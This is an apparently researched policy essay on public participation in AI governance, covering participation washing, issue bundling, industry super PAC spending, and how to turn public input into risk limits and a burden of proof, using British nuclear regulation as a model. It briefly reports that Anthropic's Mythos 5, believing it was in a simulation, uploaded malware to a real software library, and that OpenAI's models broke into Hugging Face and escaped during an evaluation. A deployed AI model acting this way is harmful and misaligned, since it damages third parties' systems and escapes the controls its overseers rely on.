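Critics call it participation washing when an organisation consults people mainly to make its own decisions look legitimate. They say that AI companies' consultations are only advisory, that a company can drop them at any time, and that it asks only questions whose answers it can accept. The record supports much of this. Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from public input, then returned to a constitution written by its own staff. In February 2026 it also abandoned its commitment to pause unilaterally, and nothing it has published suggests that it consulted the public first.

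That doesn't show that the companies acted in bad faith. Anthropic published its raw data and a list of its own doubtful decisions, which a company interested only in publicity had little reason to do. Democracy Technologies noted in *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* that OpenAI described its grants as a complement to government regulation and not a substitute. But two years later its lobbyists opposed the California bill to restrict companion chatbots for children. A company that consults the public about how its chatbot should behave while fighting a law on the same product is using consultation as a substitute for regulation.

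The best defence of these exercises is that they are fast. The Collective Intelligence Project argues in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that AI agents are already in use, so somebody is setting their limits now, with or without the public. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its rules on the most powerful models until August 2026. Anthropic put a principle from its 2023 experiment into Claude within about five months of publishing the results. But laws can sometimes move faster. California went from the veto of its chatbot bill to Adam's Law in 11 months, and companies can't reverse that law by themselves.

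Speed also helps only if the model follows its principles. Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic told a Harvard audience in September 2026 that Claude does not always follow its constitution. In one test, Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. The constitution already contained a rule against this, so a public vote for the same rule would not have prevented it.

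## How AI controversies become vehicles for other causes

Like AI companies, other organisations use public concern about AI for their own purposes. Campaign groups want signatures and donations, parties want votes, and industries want lighter rules. Much of this is ordinary politics, and some of it helps, because a group with staff and a mailing list can keep pressing a complaint after news coverage fades. But it can also direct people's anger towards something they never asked for, or lose supporters for a sensible safety rule by tying it to other demands.

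### Issue bundling

After voters backed limits on data centres in 40 of the 41 local measures in November 2026, several groups offered interpretations of the result. Elizabeth Bast, who runs the anti-fossil-fuel group Oil Change Action, told reporters that voters were fed up with President Trump's agenda of "fossil fuel giveaways, illegal and immoral wars" and unchecked data centres, according to Mother Jones. This is issue bundling, in which political questions are joined so that support for one is taken as support for all.

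None of the 41 measures mentioned oil or war. More than half were in Ohio, which Trump won by 11 points in 2024, and most Republicans oppose a data centre near their homes. Many people who voted for limits had therefore probably also voted for Trump. Bast's reading fits the congressional elections better. Democrats gained at least 45 House seats, but Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) attributes that mainly to anger over the economy and Trump's performance.

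AI safety campaigners bundle issues too. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the strongest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and increased funding for the federal body that tests models. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to the political funding network Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. The policy analyst Anton Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the advertisements left out the draft's safety rules and linked the override to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings.

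Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and the group had a real objection, since some state laws protect children from chatbots. But viewers would not have learned from the advertisement that defeating the draft also meant defeating national rules on frontier AI. Leicht doubts that the bill would have passed anyway. He worries more that other politicians may conclude that any compromise on AI safety will bring them an advertisement like the one Trahan faced.

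### Petitions that collect contacts

Many American petitions about AI also recruit supporters for the groups that run them. Color Of Change's *No New Data Centers* calls for a moratorium on the grounds that Black communities are paying for the AI boom. According to the small print, signers will receive regular messages from the racial justice group, and those who give a mobile number also agree to texts from its "affiliated entities". People who use Food & Water Watch's form to defend local control over data centres consent to updates about food, water and climate issues. Stand.earth asks people who have signed *AI data centers must run around the clock on renewable energy* for a donation and help with its "other critical campaigns".

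Earthjustice's *Urge your State Senator to pass crucial legislation on data centers* signs participants up for emails from the environmental law group, though they can opt out. A petition by The Swarm has similar terms, and its host site may also show signers material from other organisations. Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Add your name to demand safeguards on A.I. data centers* is on her campaign website, so signers give their details to someone who also needs votes and donations.

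All of this is legal, and most of these groups disclose it. Food & Water Watch was working on water long before data centres started using so much of it. A group may also help its supporters more if it can contact them again. The small print shows what organisations may do with the contacts, but there is little public evidence of what they actually do. The main risk is that a group measuring success by the size of its list gains from an alarming petition even if Congress never reads it.

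Petition signers may also get something different from what the title suggests. *Congress: Pause AI Until Climate & Communities are Considered*, a petition by the campaign group Dream.Org, asks for the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced that bill to stop new data centres until strong federal AI rules are in place. Developers could keep training models in their existing data centres, so the bill would not pause AI in the sense that many people worried about superintelligence mean.

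### Party competition

Competing parties can steer a grievance towards the remedy that suits them best. An online form from the Pennsylvania House Democrats invites residents to demand action on data centres and sends their messages to Joe Pittman and Kim Ward, the Republican leaders of the state senate. The Democrats complain that only one of the nine bipartisan bills the House passed became law. The form helps them blame the Republicans, but residents could also get what they want from it, because the bills would cut utility costs and give towns more say.

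In Alabama, the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that mostly supports Democrats, spent $300,000 on digital advertisements blaming data centres for higher power bills. The advertisements targeted Rhett Marques, a Republican who supported data centres and lost to the Democratic congressman Shomari Figures. Mother Jones reports that the group claimed credit for his defeat, but the race was also influenced by a dispute over racial gerrymandering, and one contest can't show which issue decided it.

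Republicans also took up power bills. In September the House prepared to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which aims to protect households from the energy costs of data centres, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson said at the time that companies, not Congress, should be responsible for policing AI safety. It's easier for both parties to promise lower bills than to decide when a developer must stop training a model, so competition for angry voters led to more activity on electricity than on model testing.

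Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Dozens of Democrats won after running against the technology industry. In another poll, more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. That is hard to reconcile with the June poll, in which only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but people will also call many issues major factors when pollsters ask about them one at a time.

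### Industry money and astroturfing

Leading the Future and Public First, two networks funded largely by people in the AI industry, competed to influence the 2026 elections through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override stricter state laws, while Public First wants stronger regulation.

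| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Andreessen Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | Dario Amodei and other AI safety advocates |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The totals come from NDTV Profit, and Public First supplied its own. The success rates are weak evidence of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and two of its races were still undecided at the time of the count.

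Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, covers its first four and a half months, to the end of 2025. In that time the group received $25 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman, and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity. It reported no small donations. Public First's network also depends on the industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network on condition that none of it went to elections. Such conditions have limits, since a gift for one purpose can free other money for another.

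Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a spending tracker by the technology critic Molly White, lists an affiliated nonprofit called Build American AI. The nonprofit runs "grassroots" campaigns against stricter regulation and presents them as evidence of broad public support, but the law does not require it to name its donors. This looks like astroturfing, though proving it would require the donor list, and some people sincerely favour lighter rules. Still, the affiliated super PAC's lack of small donors is a reason to doubt any claim of mass support.

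Supporters of data centres make the same accusation about their opponents. According to a petition by Demand Progress, a progressive group that is hardly neutral, the investor Kevin O'Leary blamed "nefarious" foreign actors for opposition to his planned complex in Utah, and the interior secretary agreed. But local residents organised most of the November ballot initiatives, and opposition in national polls is far too broad for a foreign campaign to have created it, though foreign accounts may well have spread some anti-AI posts.

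The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic committee, spent about $8.3 million against Bores, while a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Some of Think Big's ads attacked Bores over immigration enforcement because he had once worked for Palantir, a data company with government immigration contracts. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, is among Leading the Future's backers. People who voted against Bores because of his work for Palantir were helping a campaign against AI regulation.

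The cryptocurrency industry had already tested this approach. Its network, Fairshake, pays for advertisements that usually don't mention cryptocurrency, Citation Needed reports. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) counts $189 million in donations from crypto companies for the 2026 elections, more than a third of all corporate money in its analysis.

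In a 2025 essay, Leicht predicted that AI companies would struggle to copy Fairshake. Few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so politicians lost nothing by giving in. But voters do care about jobs, children and power bills, and a candidate can win support by complaining of being targeted by big technology companies. Events in the rest of 2026 mostly matched his prediction. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Greg Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the Bores campaign. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting the Republican Byron Donalds for governor, and Donalds then endorsed state AI rules.

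Still, the industry can benefit without changing voters' minds. It's easier to block a bill in Congress than to pass one, and access to lawmakers helps block bills. Leicht says congressional leaders have also encouraged members not to take a position on AI, because the two networks turn every race they enter into a fight about AI.

Elon Musk gave far more than either network. Counts based on official filings put his midterm donations at $486 million to $515 million. The higher figure comes from Infobae's *Elon Musk donó más de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (2026), which also reports that his own committee returned $20.3 million to him after the election. The New York Times' earlier count was $474 million. *‘I’ve done enough’* (Stanciuc, 2026) called that amount a record for a donor who was not on the ballot. Mother Jones used the same count and described the money as going partly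 to "pro-AI candidates".

Little of Musk's political spending was about AI, although his company xAI would gain from a friendly Congress. At least $215 million of it supported Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, who lost with just under 43% of the vote. Musk had endorsed a slowdown in AI development in September. Counting his donations as AI money makes the industry's campaign look about ten times larger than it was, and treats support for one party as a position on AI.

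### Leaders who bring their followers along

Followers may trust a leader enough to accept a new cause from them. The Swedish activist Greta Thunberg became famous for demanding action on climate change, and in late 2023 she began campaigning for Palestinians too. At a climate march in Amsterdam that November, she gave the microphone to a Palestinian speaker. A man then climbed onto the stage and said he had come for a climate demonstration. Thunberg believed the causes belong together, and many of her followers agree. But the German branch of her movement, Fridays for Future, publicly distanced itself from her position, and the argument drew attention away from the march's climate message.

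Organisations can also redirect their supporters to a new cause without any dispute. The March of Dimes raised money to defeat polio in the United States. After the vaccine succeeded in the 1950s, the charity's leaders turned to birth defects and kept its volunteers and donor network. Few people would call that a betrayal, because the harm the volunteers had joined to fight was nearly gone.

With AI, leaders have mostly brought existing followers to the new subject. The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* is by a conservative writer who had helped the broadcaster Glenn Beck with a book about the "Great Reset", a World Economic Forum programme that many conservatives see as a plan for elite control. The writer shares Sanders's fears about jobs, privacy and unaccountable technology companies. His readers meet AI as the latest part of the Great Reset story. They may come to support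 limits on AI companies, but they are also likely to distrust any international body that offers to enforce them.

One example came on 15 September 2026, when Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, invited nearly 300 people. Both men attacked rich technology executives as "oligarchs" and said that AI was moving too fast.

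Sanders and Bannon proposed very different remedies, each fitting AI into a programme he already had. Sanders wanted Congress to ban superintelligence and wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted executive action instead of legislation, according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*. The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* reports that he also called for a "quarantine" that would bar Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories and cut China off from advanced chips. A treaty would probably require each country to inspect the other's facilities, which would be very hard to combine with a quarantine, so anyone who backed one remedy would be working against the other.

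### The argument against a second cause

The strictest response to this is the July 2026 essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, which argues that people who say AI could kill everyone lose credibility when they also campaign on housing, immigration or the Middle East. It compares them to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035 but also posts constantly about zoning reform, so that people wonder how seriously she takes the asteroid.

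The essay distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, such as limits on computing power, licensing and treaties, from "hobby" politics, which covers everything else. It doesn't ask AI safety advocates to avoid politics, but it recommends that safety organisations take no position on anything but AI, and endorse candidates only on the basis of AI safety, if at all. It also recommends that people keep their other causes more private the more public their safety role is, and that the movement recruit champions on both the left and the right.

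Climate change is the essay's main evidence. Its message was as universal as possible, but it still became a partisan issue in the United States. The writer gives three reasons. Industries threatened by regulation spent heavily on making the subject look left-wing. The remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, resembled what the left already wanted. Climate activists then commented on every other cause, which convinced doubtful Republicans that climate policy came with those causes.

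Research supports the first reason well. In 2016 the sociologist Justin Farrell analysed more than 40,000 texts from 164 organisations that opposed action on climate change. Those with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarising material, and their themes differed from those of the other groups. The timing of the partisan split also suggests that politicians and lobbies caused much of it. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright found from Gallup polls that in the late 1990s about half of both Republicans and Democrats thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did.

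"Party Cues in the News" (2021), by Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, examined several decades of news coverage to see whose statements came before changes in opinion. It found that Republican voters' scepticism about climate change followed statements by Democratic politicians more closely than statements by Republicans. Republican voters apparently noticed that Democrats had adopted the issue and turned against it. This fits the essay's second reason, but it puts much of the responsibility on prominent Democrats such as Al Gore and little on activists with too many causes.

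Evidence for the third reason is weak. The Green New Deal of 2019 is a good test because it joined climate policy to a job guarantee and other social programmes. Abel Gustafson and colleagues found that 64% of Republicans supported it in December 2018, when few people had heard of it and the survey's description named no politicians. By the following April, after months of attacks on it and its Democratic sponsors, Republican support had fallen to 44%. In a 2020 experiment, Parrish Bergquist, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that adding affordable housing or a higher minimum wage to a climate package made Americans more likely to support it. Survey participants don't face a hostile advertising campaign, so a real package may do worse. But the two studies suggest that a package repels people mainly when they learn that the other party sponsors it.

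If climate is a guide, recruiting politicians from both parties matters more than stopping campaigners from posting about housing. The American pattern isn't inevitable. A commenter on the essay pointed out that almost half of prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favour climate action.

### How far opinion on AI has split by party

So far, Americans' opinions on AI differ by party much more in strength than in direction. The energy news site Heatmap asked about data centres in summer 2026, and The New Republic reported each group's opposition minus its support.

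| Group | Opposition minus support |
|---|---|
| Republicans | 43 points |
| Independents | 65 points |
| Democrats | 75 points |
| Rural voters | 63 points |

A 32-point gap between the parties is large, but a Republican official who listened only to Republican voters would still have reason to oppose a local data centre. On climate, by contrast, most Democrats and most Republicans ended up on opposite sides.

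Regulation shows a similar pattern, with majorities of both parties wanting more of it in Navigator Research's October poll. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* reports an earlier survey in which over three-quarters of Republicans agreed that the country "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines" for a decade. But the question also described AI's advances as exciting and risky, and the publisher campaigns on the issue, so the result probably overstates support a little. In the CNBC poll that UA.News cites, 52% of voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules and 32% did not, but UA.News gives no breakdown by party.

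Republicans and Democrats differ more over whom they trust to regulate AI than over how much it concerns them. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of each party felt more concerned than excited about AI, but 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. That gap in trust probably reflects who was president. A federal testing agency might therefore lose one party's support whenever the presidency changes parties, even if views about the danger stay the same.

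Merkley and Stecula's finding suggests how the gap could still widen. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and many new Democratic members of Congress won by attacking the industry. If voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Republican opposition to data centres may not turn into support for testing. Campaign spending has not yet split along party lines. In Florida's 25th district, a committee that favours stricter AI rules spent nearly $857,000 supporting the Republican, while Leading the Future's network backed the Democrat.

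### The case for breadth

People who favour broad coalitions can point to the defeat of a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, which Congress considered in 2025. Child-safety groups, unions, Republican and Democratic state officials and AI safety organisations all opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Few of these groups would have won alone. Leicht observed that year that the technology investors around Trump liked to attack AI safety advocates partly because the Republican Party had none to offend. Such attacks are politically riskier when the advocates have allies with voters behind them.

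The Future of Life Institute has tried to make that kind of alliance permanent. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has 33 principles, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that companies must be accountable for the harm it does. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America and the campaign group Pause AI. Speakers at the September assembly included Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn, Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco.

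The declaration shows that these groups can agree on principles, but it doesn't show whether they can agree on a law. A broad coalition can block a bill more easily than pass one, because its members can oppose a bill for different reasons but must accept the same compromise to pass it. Leicht doubts that unions, child-safety groups and populists would ever trade state powers for narrow rules on frontier models. He also warns that populists support AI safety mostly because AI is unpopular, and may drop their commitments once they have to govern.

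In *The Flood*, Leicht proposes many separate safety groups, each speaking to a different political camp, instead of one coalition. Employees of AI companies are about to become rich as their companies sell shares, and he expects many of them to spend on politics. If all the money went through a few organisations, opponents could easily attack them as a clique. With more groups, a donor in San Francisco could fund a message that Republicans would accept. His plan would still leave AI workers paying for much of the debate, and he concedes that it may look undemocratic.

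A deeper objection to the second-cause argument is that some causes it might call unrelated are part of the same grievance as anger over AI. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, told Mother Jones that people he met on doorsteps almost always raised data centres and utility bills. Residents of Memphis campaigned against pollution from xAI's data centre, and Black environmental groups had made similar complaints about factories for generations. They also wanted a say in what companies build near them, which is close to what Sanders wants for decisions about frontier models. Someone whose main complaint is that a few companies decide everything is objecting to corporate power itself, and a safety standard written by those companies would not address that.

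Keeping a distance from other movements can also do harm. One commenter on the essay argued that AI safety advocates' dislike of the left had led many of them to join commercial laboratories that then raced one another. The essayist replied that most laboratory staff were apolitical and that much of the left didn't believe AI would work well enough to be dangerous.

### Telling a related cause from an unrelated one

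People can disagree in good faith about which causes belong together, so it helps to ask specific questions about each campaign. Would its demand reduce the harm that made people angry? Who controls the money and the contact list? Would the campaign stop if the harm were fixed?

| Campaign | Would the demand reduce the harm? | Who controls the money and list? | Would it stop if the harm were fixed? |
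|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa's data-centre law | Yes, for local noise, land and water | Local volunteers | Probably |
| Pennsylvania Democrats' form | Partly, through lower bills and more disclosure | A party caucus | Perhaps, but the party would look for another issue |
| Oil Change Action's reading of the votes | Not the part about war | A national climate group | No, because its main aim is to end fossil fuels |
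| Bannon's quarantine of China | Not for harm from American models | Bannon and his media operation | Unlikely, because he wanted a break with China anyway |
| Leading the Future | No, because it opposes stricter rules | A few investors and executives | Not applicable |

The first question matters most. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so removing Chinese nationals from American laboratories would not have prevented the incident that alarmed so many people. A cause such as opposition to war can pass this test in one form and fail it in another. An objection to AI choosing military targets concerns an AI harm, but an objection to a war as a whole does not, even if the army uses AI.

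Control of the money and the list is easier to check, because election filings and small print are public, but it is weaker evidence. Anthropic's donations serve its commercial interests in some ways, but the rules it supports could still be good. An outside funder is a reason to examine the demand more closely, especially if the funder is undisclosed.

The last question needs care with campaigns that want a lasting rule. Ottawa's residents had a good reason to continue after the city cancelled the developer's contract, because the commission could have signed another. A campaign is more suspect if it keeps the same supporters and enemy after winning but changes its demands.

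Even a campaign that passes all three tests may, like the local data-centre votes, set no rule on the safety of AI models.

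## Turning public input into a safety rule

The instruction "make AI safe" is too vague for any developer to follow. A workable rule has to name a harm, set a limit on its risk, specify how to measure that risk, and give someone the power to act when a company exceeds the limit. Petitions, ballots and panels usually only name the harm, and even a good recommendation can lose its meaning when officials fill in the rest.

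### Four parts of a safety decision

Suppose a government wants a rule about AI models that break into other organisations' computers, as OpenAI's did in July. The people who would bear the risk should say which harms count and how much risk they will tolerate. They might care far more about a hospital losing access to its records for a day than about a shop losing its customer list, and an engineer has no special authority to correct them on that.

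Few members of the public have the skills to estimate how likely a break-in is, so independent evaluators should do it. Legislators should then put the limit into law, because voters can remove them from office, and a regulator can update the tests as models change.

The wording of a rule determines which companies it covers. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft federal bill whose rules would apply to a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A panel that asked for a rule on "all powerful AI" would want to know that such a bill could exempt a smaller company with a dangerous model.

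Someone also has to check whether companies follow the rule. Auditors can inspect records, but employees and injured people often learn of a failure first, so the law should protect those who report harm and let victims sue. Under the plan Dario Amodei published in November, companies would remain liable for harm even if they had met every new requirement, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A court could then compensate people harmed because a rule was too weak, without waiting for Congress to change it.

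### Sizewell B and tolerable risk

Britain tried in the 1980s to connect public opinion with numerical safety limits. Sir Frank Layfield, a barrister, led a public inquiry from January 1983 to March 1985 into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. In *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*, Layfield (1987) recommended that the national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publish guidelines on tolerable risks to workers and the public. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that people had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear regulation.

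The government approved the station in March 1987, before the regulator had published any such guidelines. That December, ministers told Parliament to expect a discussion document in the new year, according to Hansard (1987), the official record. It came out on 4 February (Hansard, 1988), too late for the station that had prompted it but in time for a second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset.

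The Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it and attaches numbers to both. People accept a risk if they will take it more or less as it is. They tolerate one if they will live with it to gain a benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly and expect further reductions where possible.

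| Yearly risk of death | Meaning | A comparable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Most that any large group of workers should bear | Work in the riskier jobs in mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | Dying in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations, added in 1992 | Accidents at work in the safest industries |
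| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable | Electrocution at home |

The regulator would refuse an activity with a risk above the limit in any ordinary circumstances. It would ask for no further improvement if the risk was below the broadly acceptable level. Between the two levels, meeting the limit was not enough, and an operator had to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further was grossly out of proportion to the gain.

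The regulator chose these numbers without asking the public to set them. It started from the risk that workers in dangerous jobs already ran and set the limit for the public at a tenth of that. The risk workers ran is a doubtful guide to what people think is fair, since many miners had little choice of job. But the regulator did invite comments, and published all of them in November 1988.

Michael Barnes, who ran the Hinkley Point inquiry, then examined the document and proposed stricter figures. The regulator adopted his 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations, but not for every industry. It declined to adopt his average of 1 in 5,000 for workers as a standard, because the result would depend on which workers a company counted. Barnes was a barrister rather than a panel of citizens, but the regulator gave a specific answer to each of his proposals, which most petitioners don't receive.

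The system also kept the people who set the principles out of individual cases. A commission representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public oversaw the regulator, but the law barred the commission from telling inspectors whether to license a particular plant. Under a similar rule, citizens could help set an AI regulator's limits without having to judge particular models.

A limit on each person's risk is not enough for disasters, because the same limit can allow very different outcomes. If each of 60 million people faces a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, that could mean about 6,000 separate deaths a year, or a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that everyone dies at once. The regulator therefore considered large accidents separately. In 1988 it suggested that Britain could tolerate at most one considerable accident every 10,000 years from a whole programme of modern reactors. In 1992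 it applied the limit to each plant instead, because nobody knew what risks future designs would carry.

Some insiders' estimates of the risk from AI are far above any of these figures. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, or more than 1% a year. That is at least 100 times the maximum risk the British regulator would tolerate for a member of the public, and roughly the risk it gave for five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend. His figure is a personal judgement, and other experts' estimates are much lower.

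### Who has to prove what

When estimates vary this widely, a limit does little to decide whether a model is acceptable until the law also says who must prove that the model meets it. Suppose a panel chosen by lot will tolerate a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a new model causes an accident killing at least 1,000 people. Evaluators test the model and estimate the chance at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

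If the government has to prove that the model exceeds the limit, it will probably fail, because the low estimate is a tenth of the limit. The developer can then go ahead. If the developer has to prove that the model meets the limit, the developer will probably fail, because the high estimate is ten times the limit. The model then has to wait. The panel's limit and the evaluators' findings are the same in both cases.

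Taking the middle of the range doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how the middle is calculated. Counted in factors of ten, the midpoint is 1 in 10,000, exactly the limit. But if the two ends of the range are equally likely, the average chance is about 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. The choice of average could decide whether a model passes, so the rule should specify it before any testing begins.

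Placing the burden of proof on either the government or developers leads to mistakes. Suppose ten models get the same range, but seven are at the safe end and three are at the dangerous end. If the government bears the burden, three dangerous models get through, while if developers bear it, seven safe ones have to wait, at least until better tests can tell them apart. How to weigh those mistakes is a question of values, so the panel should decide that as well as the limit.

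The panel would also have to say whether its limit applies to each model or to all models combined. If 20 models each just meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance that at least one causes such an accident is about 1 in 500 a year. The Health and Safety Executive raised the same problem about building a family of reactors.

British nuclear law requires an operator to show that its plant is safe enough, in a documented argument called a safety case. The operator needs a licence before it starts building, and it can't even restart a reactor after a routine inspection without the inspectors' consent.

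Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden of proof on the government. According to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would probably struggle to persuade the judge if its evaluators could only put the risk "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000".

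One good reason to involve a court is that a judge could have demanded that the Commerce Department explain its sudden June order against Anthropic. But a court can review a regulator's reasons after it acts, without making it prove the danger first. The law could put the burden of proof on developers for the few models that cross a dangerous capability threshold, and on the government for all others.

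### Why AI risk is harder to estimate than reactor risk

Engineers estimate a reactor's risk from the rough failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. They work out which combinations of failures would release radioactivity, then combine the probabilities. The British regulator warned against taking the results literally. Its 1988 calculations put the yearly chance of an uncontrolled release at about 1 in a million, but it allowed for up to 1 in 100,000 because it could not calculate factors such as human error.

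An AI model has no list of parts with known failure rates. Its developer trains it on data instead of designing each function, and can explain only some of its behaviour. Experience with earlier models helps less than experience with reactors, because developers replace their best models within months, while a reactor can run for decades.

The regulator was cautious even about ordinary software. It would not accept a claim that a computer program in a reactor's safety system failed less than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed, and it required a simpler hard-wired backup. Testers can't try every combination of inputs. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses, they would need about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure. At that failure rate, a chatbot that handled a billion requests a day would fail 100,000 times a day, though most of the failures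 would be harmless.

The tests are also hard to make realistic. Mythos 5's malware upload suggests that a model's behaviour can depend partly on whether the situation appears real to it. People try to make models misbehave, and change their methods when developers block the old ones. Testing can itself be dangerous. The Chernobyl reactor exploded during an experiment for which its operators had disabled safety systems, and OpenAI's models broke out during an evaluation.

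For AI, a yearly probability works better as a statement of what the public will tolerate than as a test that a company must pass. Evaluators can check more concrete requirements, such as whether skilled testers can get a model to leave its test environment, or whether a separate system can shut it down. The British regulator similarly turned its general figures into detailed principles for inspectors. Evaluators should still publish their range of probability estimates, because a range that spans a factor of 100 shows the public how uncertain the estimates are.

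### What makes public input effective

In 2000 the British researchers Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer proposed nine criteria for judging public participation. Five, such as independence and influence on policy, concern whether the wider public will accept the process. The other four, such as access to information and a clearly defined task, concern whether participants can do the job well. The criteria come mostly from the opinions of academics and practitioners. *Analysis of a normative framework* (2008), which reports a test of one set of criteria on Britain's GM debate, found little empirical evidence for the benefits that advocates claim for public engagement. The criteria are therefore a sensible checklist, but they have not been shown to produce good results.

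The first practical question about public input on AI is when to seek it. Rowe and Frewer wanted the public involved as soon as value judgements arise, but not necessarily in the technical assessment of risk. For a safety rule, that means before officials choose the threshold. The question put to the public should also be specific. Officials can read almost anything into answers to "How should we govern AI?" They have less room to do so if the question is "How many days should a developer wait, given these estimates of the benefit and cost?"

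The organisers should be independent of both the developers and the ministry that wants the rule. Rowe and Frewer suggested a steering committee drawn from different bodies or neutral organisations. They noted that a government can allow this independence and still keep control if it says beforehand how it will use the result. The participants should resemble the population, which usually means choosing them by lot.

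The authority should also promise a reasoned reply to each recommendation by a fixed date, because a general response would let the government skip the awkward points. Finally, it should state in advance what effect the recommendations will have. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for this, modelled partly on the levels of automation in self-driving cars.

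| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the company or government decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice, which the authority interprets as it wishes |
| 2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible and within the agreed limits |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition occurs, and makes binding decisions |
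| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

They place both Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution and Meta's forums at about level 1. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts, reaches level 4, although Meta did not design it to represent the public. A high level therefore does not guarantee a democratic process, and requiring an authority to follow a badly run process can make matters worse.

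Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when its consequences fall on outsiders who can't easily avoid them and are large enough to justify the cost. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release.

Level 2 seems to fit such a threshold best. The panel's limit would become the rule unless the legislature or regulator rejected it and published its reasons by a set date. Elected politicians could still overrule the panel, but they would have to do so openly, and they could no longer block a proposal by doing nothing.

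Level 4's recurring panels are worth borrowing even if their results don't bind anyone. A law could require a new panel every two years, or whenever evaluators found a dangerous new capability. The review would then take place even if the public had lost interest in AI.

### Where citizens could enter the current arrangements

Under the main arrangements for frontier AI, no one asks a representative group of citizens a specific question, and no one has to respond to such a group. Most of these arrangements have a stage where officials could add both the question and the duty to respond.

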